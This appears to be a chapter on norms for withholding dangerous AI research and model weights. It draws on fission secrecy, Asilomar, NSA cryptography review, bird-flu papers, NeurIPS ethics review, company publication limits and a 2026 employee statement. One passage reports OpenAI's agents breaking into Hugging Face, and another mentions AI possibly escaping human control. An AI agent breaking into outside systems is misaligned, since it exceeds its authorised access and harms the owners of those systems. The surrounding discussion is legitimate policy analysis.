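The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions necessary for aims such as national security and preventing crime. It does not rule out prior restraints, though judges examine them closely. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights considered British orders that had stopped newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. The court accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards, when the information was no longer secret. European judges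 might also be more willing to uphold an order blocking a dangerous model before its release than one issued after thousands of people had copied it.

China's constitution also promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts can't use it to strike down laws, so Moonshot could hardly challenge a licence rule as Bernstein did. An American ruling that weights are speech would bind only American governments. It might let a company in California publish a model over the federal government's objections, but the European Commission could still order it to withdraw the model from the European market.

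## Professional conscience and publication norms

The First Amendment would make it hard for the US government to stop a researcher from publishing a paper on how to build a dangerous model, but the researcher can still decide not to publish it. Physicists, biologists and cryptographers have tried to hold back dangerous work when no law required it, with mixed results, and people in AI have borrowed from their attempts.

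### Refusal, codes and peer pressure

Some researchers stop working in a field because they object to how its results are used. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in images. In February 2020 he announced that he had given up computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy. Other researchers continued the work without him and published YOLOv4 two months later.

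Professional societies try to make restraint a shared duty through codes of ethics. In its code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, tells members to avoid harm and to report signs of danger. It also praises people who contribute free and open-source software, so someone deciding whether to publish a powerful model could cite the code to support either choice. Members who break the code can lose their membership, but they don't need it to train a model. A doctor who loses a medical licence, by contrast, has to stop practising.

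Colleagues' opinions probably matter more, since researchers depend on each other for jobs and invitations. Conversations with other researchers persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. But peer pressure can depend heavily on how work is labelled. One of Shevlane's interviewees thought that any friend at Berkeley who worked on autonomous weapons would probably be ostracised, but said that many people there worked on computer vision very close to surveillance and nobody questioned it.

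Journals, conferences and employers have more formal power, because journals and conferences can refuse to publish a paper and employers can forbid their staff to publish one. An unemployed physicist started the best-known attempt to use journals in this way.

### The campaign to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, had worried about nuclear bombs since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work and found secrecy alien.

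In January 1939, news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction could perhaps power a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who was studying the question at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality.

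Only one other group, led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris, was doing similar experiments. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February, but according to their surviving letters, he warned only that a cable about secrecy might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi deferred to his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to record who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group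 in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

Joliot refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He had also seen a news report wrongly suggesting that Americans had already published the same discovery. Later in April he told Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that a pact would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

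On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

In 1940 Szilard tried again to keep a result secret, with more success. Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which determined whether carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him too. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

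In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published research on a step towards making plutonium, without realising its importance for bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided whether to print them. This arrangement began well over a year before the United States entered the war. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, reports that it was purely voluntary and that scientists cooperated completely.

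### Genes, codes and bird flu

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. *Trust in Science* identifies two kinds of these experiments. One put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that could copy itself, and the other did the same with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

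Researchers observed the pause until they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. There they agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. According to Quartz, Berg observed that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not their own, and one participant warned of government interference if they did nothing. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

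Cryptographers had less reason to cooperate. In the 1970s, academics began publishing strong encryption methods, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) feared would make foreign messages harder to read. In 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such papers might break export law. After further disputes, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them.

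Some authors sent their papers and others ignored the scheme. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and Xerox agreed. But reviewers already had copies, and the programmer John Gilmore got one and posted it online.

The bird flu case began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and in January 2012 flu researchers paused such experiments for 60 days, later extended to a year. But nobody found a workable way to share the details only with the scientists and health officials who needed them.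 In March the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and the journals had published both by the end of June.

| Case | Who asked | Who complied | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and a few friends | Columbia and several other laboratories, but not Joliot's | The plan collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Breit, through a scientific committee | American editors and authors | It lasted through the war |
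| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Berg and ten colleagues | Researchers in the field | Work resumed under safety rules |
| Cryptography, from 1981 | The NSA | Some authors and companies | Strong methods became public anyway |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | A US advisory board | Both journals and both teams | Both papers came out after a delay |

### What made restraint hold

The 1940 agreement had the great advantage that nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, at the *Physical Review*. It also protected authors' credit, since Breit promised to eventually publish their papers with the original dates. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication. But the 1939 plan had also offered to protect credit, so protecting credit can't have been enough on its own.

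The war probably made the biggest difference. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. In 1939 most physicists thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, whereas by June 1940 the German army was defeating France.

Who asked also mattered. Weart thinks the French would have found the 1939 plan more plausible if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Many cryptographers distrusted the NSA because its job was to read other people's messages, and they thought the public needed protection from that.

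Berg's request was easier to accept than the others because it was narrow and had an end date. It also concerned experiments that people had not yet done, so nobody had to withhold a discovery while a rival claimed the credit.

AI researchers have few of these advantages. They usually post papers online without waiting for an editor, and they disagree about how serious the danger is. Agreement to restrict release looks more feasible for the strongest models' weights than for methods, because only about a dozen companies can train such models, while thousands of people can come up with useful training methods. The companies are rivals, though, and some depend on open release to attract customers.

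### Six recommendations for AI

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They urged AI researchers to take misuse seriously and learn from fields such as computer security. They also suggested exploring alternatives to full publication, such as assessing a paper's risks before publishing it or sharing some results only with trusted organisations. OpenAI tried some of these ideas with GPT-2 the next year.

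The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to report more about each project, including its possible consequences and how much computing it used, and to make discussing those consequences normal. It wanted research leaders to review the consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to consider in peer review how papers address consequences, and to set up a separate process to review papers for risk.

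Early review is useful because a team may otherwise discover a danger only after committing to publish. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that finds serious risks halfway through a project whose funding requires it to publish everything. In another example, a conference rejects a paper because its authors responsibly withheld their training data. A young researcher might also avoid an employer that reviews papers for risk, because publishing everything would be better for their career. Such pressures make it hard for a careful organisation to change the norm alone.

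### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to add a statement about their work's possible effects on society and allowing technical reviewers to refer papers to ethics specialists. It made these changes after people criticised several papers from the year before, including one that described a program that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

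About 90% of authors wrote a statement instead of saying that the requirement did not apply, and the statements averaged seven sentences. Some authors resented the task. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one told Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, who surveyed researchers that year. Others thought writing a statement made people reflect on their work.

Shevlane found that the reviewers examined 13 papers in 2020. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted about 1,900 papers in total. In 2021 it recruited 105 ethics reviewers and replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds and nearly 7,000 on academic grounds, and accepted eight others on condition that their authors made changes.

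The changes were often to the wording. One of the eight papers presented a method for identifying chess players from their style of play, which could perhaps be adapted to identify anonymous writers. The authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting for studying this danger, and the conference accepted the paper. A reviewer of another paper complained that it was too optimistic about software that generates text. The authors copied the reviewer's language about an "extremely complex socio-technical problem" into the paper, which was also accepted.

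Shevlane gives four reasons why this kind of review avoids hard cases:

- **A single paper rarely causes an identifiable harm.** The 1986 paper that introduced backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights, contributed to every modern language model, but no reviewer could have predicted what people would do with it.
- **Authors want their papers accepted.** They therefore write about safe topics such as climate change. At ICLR, another conference, one team wrote that advanced AI might escape human control. A reviewer asked for something more specific to the paper, and the authors deleted the warning and said they could foresee no negative social impact.
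- **Rejection is too severe to use often.** A safety researcher agreed with Shevlane that, roughly speaking, the most dangerous papers are often the best ones. NeurIPS could hardly reject those, and in 2020 it gave the GPT-3 paper a Best Paper award.
- **Authors don't know who will use their work and can't stop them.** Reviewers therefore concentrate on things that authors can control. When a team trained a vision system partly on brain scans from monkeys, the ethics reviewers asked how it had treated the monkeys.

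The process did almost nothing to keep dangerous methods private, but the organisers described it as mainly educational, so the low number of rejections does not prove that it failed. Researchers who have to think about misuse every year may choose different projects later, though Shevlane did not try to measure this.

### Review inside companies

An employer can stop a paper before outsiders see it. According to Shevlane, OpenAI's researchers delayed the GPT-3 paper in 2020 because they feared it would speed up progress in AI before the world was ready. Three years later, the company left the model's size, design and training method out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

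Companies have since become more restrictive. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had added approval stages and was delaying papers on generative AI that it considered strategic by six months. An employee said the company had also blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with rivals. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that it had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI. OpenAI disputed this account.

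Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off its own researchers' access to it. Safety is a convincing motive here, since OpenAI gave up the use of a model it had paid to develop.

The motive for holding back a paper is often hard to judge, but the choice of papers gives some clues. A company worried mainly about misuse would hold back a method for making viruses more dangerous and publish a finding that its own chatbot gives bad medical advice. A company worried mainly about competition or its reputation would hold back the embarrassing finding, along with harmless methods that make training cheaper. DeepMind's reported delay for "strategic" papers fits the commercial explanation better. The delay may still slow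 the spread of dangerous abilities as a side effect, but it would also slow useful research.

Partnership on AI warned that a company could protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Outsiders could more easily check whether a company was doing this if it published its criteria and let an independent panel see the papers it had blocked. The Partnership has proposed a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, to advise on difficult decisions, and these experts could also serve as the panel.

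### When conscience says publish

For Fermi and Joliot, publishing was a matter of conscience as well as a way to win credit. Other scientists can correct a mistake or prepare for a danger only if they know about it. Partnership on AI thinks openness can be particularly valuable in high-stakes research because it lets more people work on reducing the harm.

Withholding work can also lead to deaths. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would use up money and delay results. He argued that researchers who believed in their mission of controlling cancer should "accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In a 1977 television interview, Berg said that calling for the pause had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to Distillations.

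Phil Zimmermann took a considerable personal risk in 1991 when he released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He feared that Congress would soon require encryption that the government could read. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over the program's export before dropping the case. Criminals have used strong encryption, but so have banks, journalists and dissidents, and few people would now want to do without it. If Zimmermann had followed the NSA's wishes, he would have deferred to an agency with an obvious interest in whether he published.

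Some AI researchers publish weights for similar reasons. EleutherAI wanted people outside large companies to be able to study how language models work and fail. It later helped produce the *Deep Ignorance* study of data filtering. Its record shows that people who publish weights can also care about safety.

The duty to publish is perhaps clearest when the subject is a company's own product. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees. She objected and lost her job, though Google said she had resigned. Google said the paper did not meet its standards, but the paper appeared at a conference the next year and became one of the most cited on the subject. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff publicly criticise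 them over risks.

These researchers wanted to publish warnings, and a warning can leave out the dangerous material. Someone who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a virus can announce the result without releasing the model or the instructions. A norm of restraint should therefore make warnings easier to publish, even when it discourages people from releasing weights. It is harder to decide whether to release weights that would help both a dissident and a criminal, and two conscientious people can reach different decisions from the same evidence.

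### Pacing the Frontier

An employer can easily replace one researcher who refuses to do something, but not a thousand. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that governments and companies might need to slow development to gain time, but that each was under pressure not to do so alone.

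The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they did not ask anyone to withhold weights or papers.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories, which had 1,134 entries on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The number had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These percentages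 seem to cover all employees, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

The statement was worded broadly enough for people with quite different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague supported the statement but opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement played down the danger. The vague wording probably attracted signatures, but it also makes it hard to tell when a company would be acting against the statement.

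Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a more specific letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An employer can accept or refuse such a demand, but *Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the government because its signatories thought no company could solve the problem alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

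A slowdown by the leading companies might mean that anyone could download the world's strongest model. The best open models are about three months behind, so they could take the lead if those companies paused for six months and other developers kept going. Working with "the open-source community", which OpenAI mentioned in its endorsement, would therefore be essential.

### People who do not share the norm

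A norm affects people who care about their standing with others who hold it. Criminals do not care what NeurIPS reviewers think of them, but they usually depend on someone else to publish a strong model. Restraint can therefore work if everyone able to publish such a model shares the norm. In 1940, German physicists had not agreed to any secrecy, but they lacked Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon because the Americans who knew it kept it secret.

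Keeping knowledge secret becomes much harder as more people have it, since one team's misjudgement can undo everyone else's restraint. A halt in publication can also reveal the work it was meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Formal promises don't always solve the problem either. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Researchers who hold back weights have even less assurance about what their rivals are doing in private, though they would notice if a rival published.

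Professional norms can influence Chinese companies, because their researchers publish at the same conferences as Americans and care about their reputations there. But open release currently improves those reputations. If American companies made a general appeal for secrecy, it would look self-serving, much as the NSA's appeal did to cryptographers.

A narrower request might work better. Researchers in Beijing and San Francisco would suffer equally from a pandemic, so they share a reason not to publish a model that could help a novice start one. They would need to agree on how to test for that ability and who runs the test. Berg and his colleagues named two kinds of experiment, so biologists could tell whether they were keeping to the pause.
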